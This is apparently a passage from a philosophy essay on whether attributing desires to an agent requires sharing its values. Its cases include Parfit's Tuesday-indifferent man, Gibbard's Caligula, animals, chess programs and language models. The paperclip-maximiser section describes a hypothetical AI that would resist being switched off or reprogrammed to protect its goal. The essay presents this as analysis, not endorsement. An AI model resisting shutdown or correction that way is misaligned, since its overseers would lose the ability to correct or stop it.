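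Now suppose the man doesn't enjoy counting grass either. An interpreter could still find out what he wants by changing his situation. If she told him the number of blades and he went home, she would conclude that he had wanted to know it. If he carried on, she might replace half of the lawn with gravel to see whether he would count that too. Tests like these could make her confident that he wanted to count grass, even though she couldn't see how anyone might want to.

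The man therefore still wants to count grass after everything that made this desire understandable is gone. To show that he values counting, the interpreter would need different evidence, such as that he defends it when people laugh or is ashamed when he skips a lawn. As with the man who turns on radios, she also relies on his having ordinary desires, such as wanting his lunch.

### Pain on other days

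In *Rationality and Time*, Derek Parfit (1984) described two men with different attitudes to time. Proximus cares more about a pain the sooner it will come, so he often puts one off even though he knows this will make it worse. Most people will recognise this in themselves. The other man, Timeless, has a stranger attitude. He is as distressed to learn that he once had a month of agony as he would be to learn that he is going to have one.

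Parfit showed how unusual Timeless is by imagining waking up in hospital without knowing which of two patients he is. One had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday and has forgotten it. The other will have a one-hour operation later today, also without anaesthetic. Parfit would hope to be the first patient, and he thought most of us would too. Timeless would rather be the second, since he would then have nine fewer hours of pain in his life.

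We can see how someone might be like Timeless, even if we couldn't become like him. Parfit thought we would be better off being like him, because we could enjoy looking back on good times as much as we enjoy looking forward to them, and we would mind less about getting old. Timeless might find us much harder to understand than we find him. If he asked why we would choose ten hours of past agony over one hour still to come, we could say only that the ten hours were over, and he wouldn't see why that mattered.

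In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described an even stranger case, a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. This man would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. No false belief explains his choice. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one suffering, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Parfit (1995) later called his attitude "purely imaginary".

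We can describe Proximus and this man with the same formula:

$$\text{concern}=w(t)\times\text{pain}$$

Here w(t) is the weight that a person gives to pain at a future time t. For Proximus, w might be 1 for this afternoon and 0.5 for a year from now. For the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, w is 0 on any future Tuesday and 1 on any other day. If he must choose between a pain of 10 on a future Tuesday and a pain of 1 on a Wednesday, his concern is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so he chooses Tuesday. An interpreter could work out either man's weights from his choices. The mathematics gives no reason to think it stranger to care about Tuesdays than about nearness.

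We could easily understand this choice if the man thought that suffering on a Tuesday earned forgiveness for his sins, or that he wouldn't remember it. Parfit excluded such explanations. The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the man seems less obviously irrational once we imagine his life in detail.

Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street considered two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he arranges to suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets this and tries to get out of it. It is almost as if another person takes over his body once a week, and we know what it is like to leave something unpleasant for someone else.

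In Street's other version, a man called Indy feels pain on Tuesdays but is indifferent to it. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain on that day each week, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of walking on hot coals, so it makes perfect sense for him to go to the dentist then.

Chappell objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays as such. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, experimenters will convince him that day that it is Wednesday, or otherwise prevent him from detaching himself from the pain. Choosing Wednesday would mean that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday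 would mean that he no longer seems reasonable.

This objection is convincing, since Street made Indy understandable by giving him a reason we share, that some pains don't bother him. But Chappell was asking whether indifference to Tuesdays is irrational, while an interpreter needs to know whether anyone has it. Chappell's test would help her find out. If a man still chose to suffer on the Tuesday after she had removed every other difference between the two days, that would be good evidence that he doesn't care about suffering on future Tuesdays. She could attribute this attitude to him without understanding how anyone could have it. She would again rely on his caring about pain on the other six days, since otherwise his choice wouldn't show that he treats Tuesdays differently.

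### Caligula without the pleasure

The grass counter and the man who ignores Tuesdays both have many ordinary desires. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a character with no ordinary aims, the "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible, and his plans never contradict one another.

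We could understand a tyrant who hurt people out of revenge, because he enjoyed having power over them, or because he liked to hear them scream. The tyrant whom the envoy had to interpret enjoyed executions. But suppose this Caligula feels no anger and gets no pleasure from hurting people. He eats only to keep up his strength, and he objects to being injured only because it interferes with his work. He wants food, health and money, as we do, but only as means, so he has none of our basic values.

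An interpreter could predict what an agent who wants other people to suffer will do, even if she doesn't share his values. If a town has only one well, she can expect him to poison it. She can translate his word for suffering even if he doesn't dislike suffering, by noticing that he applies the word to whatever makes other people cry out or run away. Once she has translated it, the rest of his plans are fairly easy to follow.

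Her own values do help her understand him. Because she cares about suffering, she notices the differences that matter to him, and he is concerned with something that already concerns her, unlike an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips. This supports part of Susan Hurley's view that values limit what we can attribute to people. But although they both care about suffering, they don't share a value, because he wants as much of it as possible and she wants as little as possible.

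Street accepted that such a person has reason to do what he does, because she thought that a person's reasons depend on what he values. Someone who rejects her theory of reasons can still say that Caligula wants people to suffer and counts it as worthwhile. If he is possible, the sharing claim is false, at least for an agent's final aims as opposed to his means. It also seems clear that we couldn't come to hold his values by learning to appreciate them, but it is less clear whether we can see how someone might hold them. We understand cruelty well when it comes with hatred or pleasure, but the less he feels of either, the more he resembles the grass counter who takes no pleasure in counting.

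### Creatures that nobody could understand

A defender of the sharing claim might say that Caligula is still fairly easy to understand, and that the claim really excludes creatures with nothing in common with us. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued that any evidence that we couldn't interpret a creature's activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He also held that only creatures that communicate with others can have thoughts. If he was right on both points, a creature we couldn't understand even in principle would have no thoughts, and so no desires or values.

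Suppose explorers on another planet find animals that click at one another in long, complicated patterns. After a century of study, no translation makes sense of the clicks, whatever the explorers assume the animals want. If someone suggested that the animals were discussing things we will never understand, Davidson would ask what makes the clicks a discussion rather than just noise, like wind in a chimney. He denied that we have any independent idea of what beliefs and desires are "really" like to compare with our best interpretation.

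Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's view makes reality depend on the limits of our minds. He imagined a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine, so nobody could ever understand Gödel's theorem or the general theory of relativity. If one of these people suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right, yet Davidson's view would imply that his suspicion made no sense. Nagel thought that other beings might be as far beyond us as we are beyond the people in his example.

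Davidson's followers can reply that his claim is only about thought, so it allows that a planet may have chemistry nobody will ever understand. They can also point out that nine-year-olds understand a great deal of what adults say, about snow and supper for instance. This gives the children good reason to think that adults have thoughts, even if some of those thoughts are too difficult for them. Davidson was mainly arguing against the possibility of a creature whose thoughts were all beyond us.

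This reply deals with the nine-year-olds, but not with Nagel's general point, because thoughts are part of reality too. The animals on the other planet might understand one another perfectly, and then their thoughts wouldn't depend on whether humans were clever enough, or similar enough to them, to understand them.

Davidson considered a related possibility, in which we can translate what people on Saturn say, and they can translate what people on Pluto say, but we can't translate anything from Pluto. Small differences between neighbouring languages might add up to one too large for us to translate across. He asked how we could know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

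We would wonder, but we might have good reason to trust the Saturnians. If they had told us the truth about everything we could check, and used what they heard from Pluto to predict when the next ship would arrive, the simplest explanation would be that the Plutonians had told them when it was coming. Even without such evidence, our inability to confirm that the Plutonians have thoughts wouldn't show that they have none.

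Davidson's argument also requires that *we* be able to understand the creature. Suppose only that every creature with thoughts must be one that somebody could interpret. The Plutonians meet this condition if the Saturnians can interpret them, or if they can interpret one another. We could conclude that they share our values only if understanding them required shared values and we had to be able to understand them.

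### How far the interpreter must see the point

The grass counter and the man who ignores future Tuesdays have ordinary desires as well as odd ones, but an interpreter might translate someone's words and find no ordinary desires at all. According to her translation, he prefers Tuesdays to Wednesdays, odd numbers of stones to even ones and grass that leans north to grass that leans south, and he never mentions anything she can imagine caring about. The translation might fit everything he has done, but she would have good reason to doubt it. Another translation, on which his words were about warmth or food, would probably fit nearly as well and make him much less surprising. The more of his values she can see the point of, the more confident she can be that she has understood him.

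This supports the requirement that an interpreter be able to see how someone might hold most of the agent's values, though not necessarily all of them. She need not share those values or be able to come to share them. She does need to reason consistently and to expect the agent to do so on the whole, which is close to the limited core of values that Lillehammer thought Davidson had established.

The interpreter also does not have to think that whatever the agent wants appears good to him. Yao sets limits on what people can see in the things they desire, but she denies that we always desire what seems good. Her limits are also specifically about human beings. An interpreter would know far less about what a Plutonian could care about, so her failure to see the point of its values would be weaker evidence that she had mistranslated it.

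## Animals and computers

Davidson's interpreter starts from a speaker's preferences between sentences. A dog has no sentences to translate and so no such preferences, though most owners would say they know what their dog wants. Computers present the opposite difficulty, because they may produce plenty of sentences and mean nothing by them.

### The dog at the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands with its paws against the oak, barking into the branches. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. We would presumably add that the dog wants to get at the cat.

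In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that only creatures with a language can think. In *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Couto (2022) finds three arguments in Davidson's writings on animals.

One argument against attributing thoughts to dogs is that thoughts involve finer distinctions than a dog's behaviour can show. Suppose a dog chases a cat up an oak that is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and we could ask her which she believed. We can't ask the dog which it believes, or whether it wants to catch the cat, the neighbour's pet or the thing that scratched it last week.

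Davidson also argued that thoughts come in large groups. A person who thinks she sees a snake must have many other beliefs about snakes, and a dog that has a thought about a tree would likewise need many beliefs about trees. Davidson saw no way of telling whether a creature that can't speak has such beliefs.

The third argument is about mistakes. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must notice a difference between what he believed and what is true. Davidson also held that nobody can have beliefs without understanding this difference, and that we learn it only by communicating with others. A creature without language would then have no beliefs, and no desires either, because desires depend on beliefs.

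The first two arguments show that our sentences don't describe a dog's wants exactly, but a rough description can still be true. We can also make the description more precise. For example, we could roll a ball across the lawn to find out whether the dog wants this cat or just anything that runs away.

The argument about mistakes is harder to answer, because what looks like correcting a mistake may often be something simpler. Young vervet monkeys often give an alarm call for the wrong thing, and the adults seem to correct them. Couto replies on Davidson's behalf that we can't tell whether the adults have noticed an error or are only reacting to a noise. Davidson compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

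Still, Davidson's requirement seems too strong. A dog that finds no cat in the oak and goes to sniff round the maple has changed its behaviour in response to what it found. Thinking "I was wrong about the oak" takes something more, and it isn't clear why the dog must be able to think this to have been wrong. Adina Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that, on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's arguments, experiments can show that at least one premise is false.

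Couto thinks Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. On her reading, he showed only that we could never confirm that they do, so we describe a dog as wanting things because this is useful, as we might describe a heat-seeking missile. Her reading fits his remark that he was offering a proposal rather than an argument, but it is harder to reconcile with his flat statement in 1975 that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another.

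### What matters to a cat

In *Mind and Value*, Jane Heal starts from the idea that any creature with a mind, human or animal, has a point of view from which things can go well or badly. Something matters to a creature, in her sense, if it is needed for things to go well from that point of view. Being healthy, having enough to eat and being able to find a warm place to sleep all matter to Heal's cat, whether or not the cat has a concept of health.

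Something can matter to a creature without being good for it. It may matter to a social animal that its young do well, and a person who cares about justice may give up her own comfort for it. What matters to a creature can also differ from what it aims at. Heal mentions someone who sets his heart on becoming a musician and then finds rehearsals and concerts boring. Another person's life may go well only because of a friend's goodwill, which she never thinks about.

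Having concepts allows more things to matter to an agent. Nothing that happens near a distant star can matter to a cat, because it can't affect her. Elections, proofs and marriages can matter to people because people can think about them.

Heal's idea gives a version of the worth claim that could apply to animals. When the cat scratches at the door of a room with a stove in it, she wants to get in, and warmth matters to her, but she needn't judge that warmth is worth having. Even this version has exceptions. A cat will chase a spot of light along a wall, and things don't seem to go any better for her when her paw lands on it, though an owner might say that the chase is what matters. Most of what cats want does matter to them, but evolution is a good explanation for this. A species whose members mostly wanted things that did nothing for them would probably die out. That explanation doesn't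 imply that wanting itself requires anything to matter to the animal.

A dog that rolls in a dead fish tests the claim that we must share values with an agent to attribute desires to it. His owner can see that he wants to do it and enjoys it, though she would never do it herself. But she understands him partly because he also likes food, company and a warm bed. We can see much less in common between ourselves and a spider. This usually makes us unsure whether anything matters to the spider at all, rather than convincing us that its values are opposed to ours.

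Animals count most clearly against the moral claim. If a tomcat wants anything, an agent can have desires without caring about fairness. Heal doesn't support the correctness claim either, because she leaves open whether what matters to a creature depends on real values it responds to or only on its own tastes.

### Why conversation is not enough

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a computer can think by having someone exchange typed messages with it and with a person. If the questioner can't tell which is which, the computer passes. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson agreed with Turing that it doesn't matter what the machine is made of. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still think of his friend as a person. He also thought the comparison with a person was a distraction,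 because something might think and still be easy to tell apart from us. So he imagined a questioner exchanging messages with just one machine, which answers in what looks like English.

A computer's good answers depend on somebody's knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. She knows which words go with which things, and may have given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. In one of Davidson's examples, a computer reports that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. We learn something from it, but the computer knows nothing about flying, Turin or the days of the week.

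To find out whether the machine means anything, the questioner has to watch it deal with things they can both perceive. It therefore needs a body that responds to many of the things she notices, though its senses needn't work like hers. If the machine types "I want to go home", that alone gives her no reason to think it wants to go anywhere. She would have some evidence if it regularly set off down the same road when it typed this.

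Davidson thought that even this might not be enough. Suppose engineers fit a computer with a camera and program it to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. When a person says this, we assume she learned the word from dogs. A man who learned it from "cogs", different animals that look exactly like dogs, would behave just as we do. But his word would apply to cogs, so he would be making a mistake when he used it for a dog. The computer has learned from neither animal, and Davidson saw no reason to think it means anything.

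He applied this to an imagined exact copy of himself, created by accident when lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and would answer questions in what sounded like English, but it would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the things it seemed to be talking about.

The example of the cogs shows that history can help determine which thing a word is about. But the man with the unusual history still means something, so we need a further argument to show that a machine with no such history means nothing. Davidson also admitted that it is unclear what kind of contact is necessary. Many people who can think about squid have only read about them. Language models also learn from what people have written, so the same question about indirect contact arises for them.

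### Wanting to win at chess

In another essay from 1990, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asked what we would have to add to a chess computer before it could want to win. He thought that a player must at least understand what winning is, and that this requires a general idea of games, rules and things people do for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with one another, change with experience and fade after repeated frustration. A person who keeps losing at chess may switch to another game, while a simple chess program keeps playing the same way however many games it has played. Davidson concluded that an agent can have one desire only if it has many others.

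Until a computer has much of the basic information that people have, Davidson would say only that ends are represented in it, as a cookery book represents a cake without wanting one. Calling a number in the program "queen_safety" doesn't settle what it stands for, just as the label "P_win" didn't in the poker example.

Someone who had read the whole program would therefore still have to interpret the machine as she interprets people, relying on her own standards of rationality. One such standard, in Davidson's example, is that anyone who believes Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If a machine seemed to break such rules all the time, we would have no basis for attributing beliefs to it. This is an argument for the coherence claim, and it doesn't require the machine to care about anything we care about. Davidson saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't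 think or have desires.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett was much readier to attribute desires to machines. *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own theory combines the two. He thought it was an objective fact that we can predict some things very well by treating them as rational agents, and he held that anything we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires.

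Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits or by working through its program. It is much quicker to suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what a good player would do. If a bishop attacks its queen, we expect it to save the queen. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*, we adopt the stance because it works, and he sometimes extended it even to a thermostat.

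When we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, we attribute very little to it in the way of values. Players often count a queen as worth nine pawns, and a program may contain a similar number, but this "value" measures how useful the queen is for winning. The program will sacrifice the queen if that forces checkmate. So we attribute to it the aim of winning and, because of that aim, a preference for keeping the queen, other things being equal, but we needn't suppose that it sees winning as worthwhile.

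We can also attribute an aim to a program without sharing it. In losing chess, each player tries to get rid of all their own pieces. Someone who mistook a losing-chess program for an ordinary one would think it played appallingly. Once they realised it was trying to lose its pieces, they could predict its moves as easily as an ordinary chess program's, even if they thought the game was silly.

Dennett told interpreters to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs or its purpose. For an animal, these include desires for food and safety. A chess program's purpose comes from the people who built it, so any value involved may be theirs.

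The example of a thermostat makes Dennett's theory seem to attribute desires too readily. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett considers the explanation that a thermostat closed a switch because it "perceived" that the temperature was below 65 degrees and "wanted" it to be 65. He contrasts the thermostat with an animal, which looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases and nothing else, so saying that the animal wants food lets us group behaviour that we couldn't otherwise group. With the thermostat, one simple mechanism already explains every case.

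This is a good reason to distinguish animals from missiles and thermostats, but it gives an odd result for the chess program. The program may protect its queen by moving her, blocking the attack or taking the attacking piece, and it probably has no single mechanism dedicated to these responses. By Bennett's test, then, saying that it wants to protect her is informative. Saying that it wants to win is less informative, because a single search procedure may produce all its moves, yet winning is its only reason for protecting her. The test seems better for judging when talk of desires is useful than for judging when a desire is really there.

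Dennett later changed his mind about machines. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that a genuine mind needs parts that themselves care about things in some simpler way. The paper develops this idea by comparing a company with a club of volunteers. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's aims come from what its members want, so they shift when the members change. The paper suggests that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more like the company and doesn't really care about winning.

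The comparison partly fits people, whose hunger, tiredness and affections all influence what they want, but it doesn't show that a desire must be made out of smaller ones. The simplest "caring" in this theory consists of physical processes that help keep one another going. It is hard to see why a system built from these processes would want something while a system that reasoned just as well without them would not.

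### The paperclip maximiser

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks we can easily conceive of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to keep calculating digits of pi or to make as many paperclips as possible. He expects intelligent aliens to be less strange than such machines, because they would have evolved and so would probably care about things like food, injury and their young.

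Bostrom's thesis doesn't directly contradict Davidson. Bostrom allows for machines so unlike us that they have nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and Davidson could agree that such a machine might fill the world with paperclips without wanting to. To test the claims about desires and values, we need a maximiser that meets Davidson's other conditions. Suppose it has cameras and arms and has spent years in a wire factory, where it learned to talk by dealing with steel, lorries and people. It has many true beliefs and wants many things, including electricity, wire and spare parts. These desires compete for its money, and it loses interest in a supplier who keeps letting it down. But it wants all these things only to make more paperclips.

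An interpreter could predict much of what the maximiser will do. Bostrom points out that many different goals give an agent reason to do similar things, such as staying in existence and keeping its present goals, because doing so makes it more likely to achieve them. The interpreter can therefore expect the maximiser to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or reprogram it. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a machine indifferent to its goals would be easier to shut down, but Bostrom's reasoning requires only that the machine choose its actions to promote a goal, however it feels about that goal.

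The same reasoning makes the final goal harder to discover, because a machine that wanted digits of pi would buy power stations too. The interpreter has to offer choices on which the two machines would differ, such as one between a tonne of wire and a faster processor. She also has to find out whether the maximiser wants paperclips or just a high number on its internal counter, which she could do by offering to change the counter. She would have to ask it, or run another test, to learn what it counts as a paperclip. A stationer could guess that a clip too small to see wouldn't do, because he knows what clips are for, but the maximiser doesn't care whether they hold paper. Like the man with the saucer of mud, it would be easier to understand if it saw some point in what it wanted, but she can find out what it wants without sharing its goal.

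If the maximiser does have desires, the five claims come out as follows:

- *The coherence claim.* The maximiser satisfies this easily, since it always prefers more paperclips to fewer and plans accordingly.
- *The worth claim.* This depends on whether it counts paperclips as worthwhile or is merely driven to make them. If it is merely driven, it has many desires and sees worth in none of them, so the claim is false.
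- *The sharing claim.* This is false either way. The interpreter may also want electricity and spare parts, but the maximiser values them only as means, and its only possible basic value is one she doesn't hold.
- *The correctness claim.* If paperclips are its one basic value, the claim is false unless it really is worth turning all the world's steel into clips that nobody will use.
- *The moral claim.* This is false, because the maximiser would treat its suppliers fairly only as long as that kept the wire coming.

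Some philosophers think that anyone who understands a moral truth will be moved by it. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if they are right, many of the combinations of goals and intelligence that Bostrom allows are impossible. Bostrom replies that an agent might be very good at finding means to its ends and still lack what it needs to grasp moral truths fully. A more direct reply might cite the tyrant who ruled the city on the river. He understood very well what his subjects would resent as unfair, but this affected only his tactics. A defender of the philosophers' view could say that he didn't *fully* understand it, but she would need to explain what he was missing, apart from being moved.

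A defender of the sharing claim must deny that the maximiser has desires. If her reason is that it shares none of our values, she assumes what she needs to prove. Heal makes a tentative suggestion that might help the defender. Heal is inclined to think that nothing can matter to a being with a body unless it cares about that body, because when we try to imagine an exception, we seem to end up imagining an organ of some larger creature. The maximiser looks after its machinery only as a means, so perhaps nothing matters to it. Even if Heal is right, this would show only that the maximiser has nothing at stake. We would need another argument to conclude that it doesn't want paperclips.

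The maximiser in the wire factory is therefore best understood as an agent whose aims we can follow without sharing them. As a counterexample to the sharing claim, it is only as strong as our reasons for thinking that a machine with its abilities and history would have desires, and nobody has built one to find out. We have much less reason to attribute desires to a maximiser that had never dealt with anything outside its own program. It might calculate how to make paperclips just as well, but as far as anyone could tell it would have no desires.

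## Preferences measured in language models

Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which is hypothetical, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can be asked what they want, and they answer fluently. They run on language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that this first stage of training produces a program that can continue almost any text plausibly but can't reliably hold a conversation. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, until it usually behaves like a helpful assistant.

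A chatbot that says it would rather write a poem than fill in a tax return may be reporting a preference, or it may be giving the sort of answer that people give or that its developers rewarded.

### What a model would need in order to want something

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what follows from interpretationism. On their version, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. For example, if we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after drinking a lot of it, and that she may want another tomorrow. Supposing that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground wouldn't help us predict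 when it will fall.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can already make a case for attributing attitudes to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers by the model's training and internal settings, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a historian of France. The model need not be conscious to have this belief, but it must be somewhat consistent, because a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs.

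None of these criteria refers to value, but they leave much of Davidson's question open. Two opposite desires predicted equally well that the woman would wrap her brother's loaf. Similarly, the criteria could show that a model has desires without showing which ones, so an interpreter would still need assumptions about what it is likely to want.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent invited everyone in the town, asked them what they would like to do and used their suggestions. Without the goal, its conversations that day would have had little in common.

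The agent's description included the goal of holding a party. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, given one's beliefs, the agent wanted the party. It may not have wanted it if a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, since the agent may have no feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine someone whose moral desires lead her to act out of duty without any pleasure. Neither theory requires the agent to think the party worthwhile. The program does ask its language model to draw general conclusions about the agent's values, but the goal was already in the description.

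Goldstein was more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a paper with Benjamin Levinstein. They take interpretationists to identify an agent's desires with the goals its actions promote, so the question is whether a model's behaviour is stable enough to promote any goal. Coding agents seem to pass this test, since they divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test the software, and revise their plans when something fails. But they get their goals from a user's instructions, they usually start each session with no memory of the last, and several layers of training and instructions influence them with no clear order of priority.

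The objection that the goals come from the user is weak, since a plumber may want to fix a tap only because a customer asked her to. The lack of a clear order of priority is a more serious objection, because a system that pursued whatever the latest wording suggested would have no lasting goal.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a list of eight marks of desire that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use to argue that language models have desires. According to the list, someone who wants a thing is typically disposed to bring it about, to be pleased when it seems to be the case, and to believe that it is good. Systems also tend to desire what is good. But a system needs only enough of these marks to have desires, so even if typical agents see good in what they want, a system could want things without seeing any good in them.

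### Value words without values

A model's statements about fairness or kindness are evidence about its values only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that they don't. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. More generally, any string of letters could mean something different in another possible language, so the speaker's attitudes must determine which language she is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack the necessary attitudes because they learn only which pieces of text tend to occur together. We read meaning into their output, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence.

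Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is that a model turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only at the start. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the model adjusts the numbers for the surrounding words, so the numbers for a bat in a cave and a bat on a cricket pitch can soon differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that distinguishing two uses of a word isn't the same as referring to animals or to sports equipment.

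They also imagine a community whose language has the same words and grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would also be the same. Suppose this community used "kind" to mean cruel and "cruel" to mean kind. Its model would produce "I prefer kindness" just as ours does, and nothing inside either model would show whether it favoured kindness or cruelty.

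Lederman and Mahowald answer that a model's words can inherit their meaning. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because the original did, even if someone copied it by accident. They argue that a language model can also pass on the meanings of words in new sentences, since it tends to produce intelligible text only because its training text was intelligible. The other community's model would then inherit that community's meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, so it doesn't preserve meanings as a photocopier does.

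Even if words can inherit meanings in this way, the model may not inherit any values. A photocopy of "Cruelty is wrong" means that cruelty is wrong, but the photocopier doesn't value kindness. Similarly, a model trained on human writing could use "fair" and "cruel" exactly as we do without caring about fairness or cruelty. The tyrant could also talk about fairness without caring about it, but the envoy could compare his words with his executions. If a chatbot only produces text, we may have little to compare its words with except more text.

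Lederman and Mahowald describe a case that inherited meaning doesn't easily explain. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had called him that in the text the model learned from. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone, so the example is some evidence that the model has intentions. But a model could intend to refer to Robespierre without judging anything to be worthwhile.

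We would have better evidence about a model's values if it controlled something. Suppose a model runs the heating in a care home and says that it would be cruel to let the residents get cold. If it turns up the heating on cold nights and finds another way to warm the rooms when the boiler breaks, its actions match what it said. But it might only be following an instruction to keep the building warm. To find out, we could instruct it to save fuel, without mentioning the residents, and see whether it still protects them.

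### Reading attitudes from inside

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes looking for attitudes in a model's internal states, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes his reason for wanting more than a list of active concepts. If a system is representing both killing and humans, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know which proposition it represents, we have to find out whether this is a goal, a prediction or only a supposition. Chalmers suggests looking for generalised versions of beliefs and desires, and doesn't assume that the system's attitudes will match the human ones exactly.

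Researchers have had some success finding representations that resemble beliefs. Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained separate programs, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When researchers altered the internal activity for a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using the information and not just storing it.

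We might do the same for desires by finding internal activity that represents a goal, strengthening it, and seeing whether the model pursues that goal more persistently. Friedman and Duede argue that even then we would need to study behaviour in many settings. They make this point about belief, which they distinguish from acceptance, or treating something as true for a practical purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. We might not be able to tell which attitude she had from her brain activity during the trial alone, but we could learn a lot by seeing whether she would leave her purse with him.

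The same difficulty could arise with desires, since the activity that occurs when a model is trying to win at chess might also occur when it writes a story about someone else trying to win. Existing probes can also detect something other than what they were trained to detect. According to Millière and Buckner, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

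I can't see how internal evidence could replace behavioural evidence, since we find out what a pattern of activity does by changing it and watching how the model's behaviour changes. But it could help us choose between desires that fit the same behaviour. It could do this without showing that the model regards anything as valuable, because a state could direct a model towards a goal without presenting that goal as good.

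### Utilities fitted to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) from their answers to questions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

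Because a model may give different answers to the same question, Mazeika and colleagues didn't assign each outcome a single utility. They gave it an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², for how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

$$\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here d is the difference between the two average utilities, s² is the sum of the two variances, and Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. Then d and s are both 1, so we would expect the model to choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages were equal, we would expect it to choose each outcome half the time.

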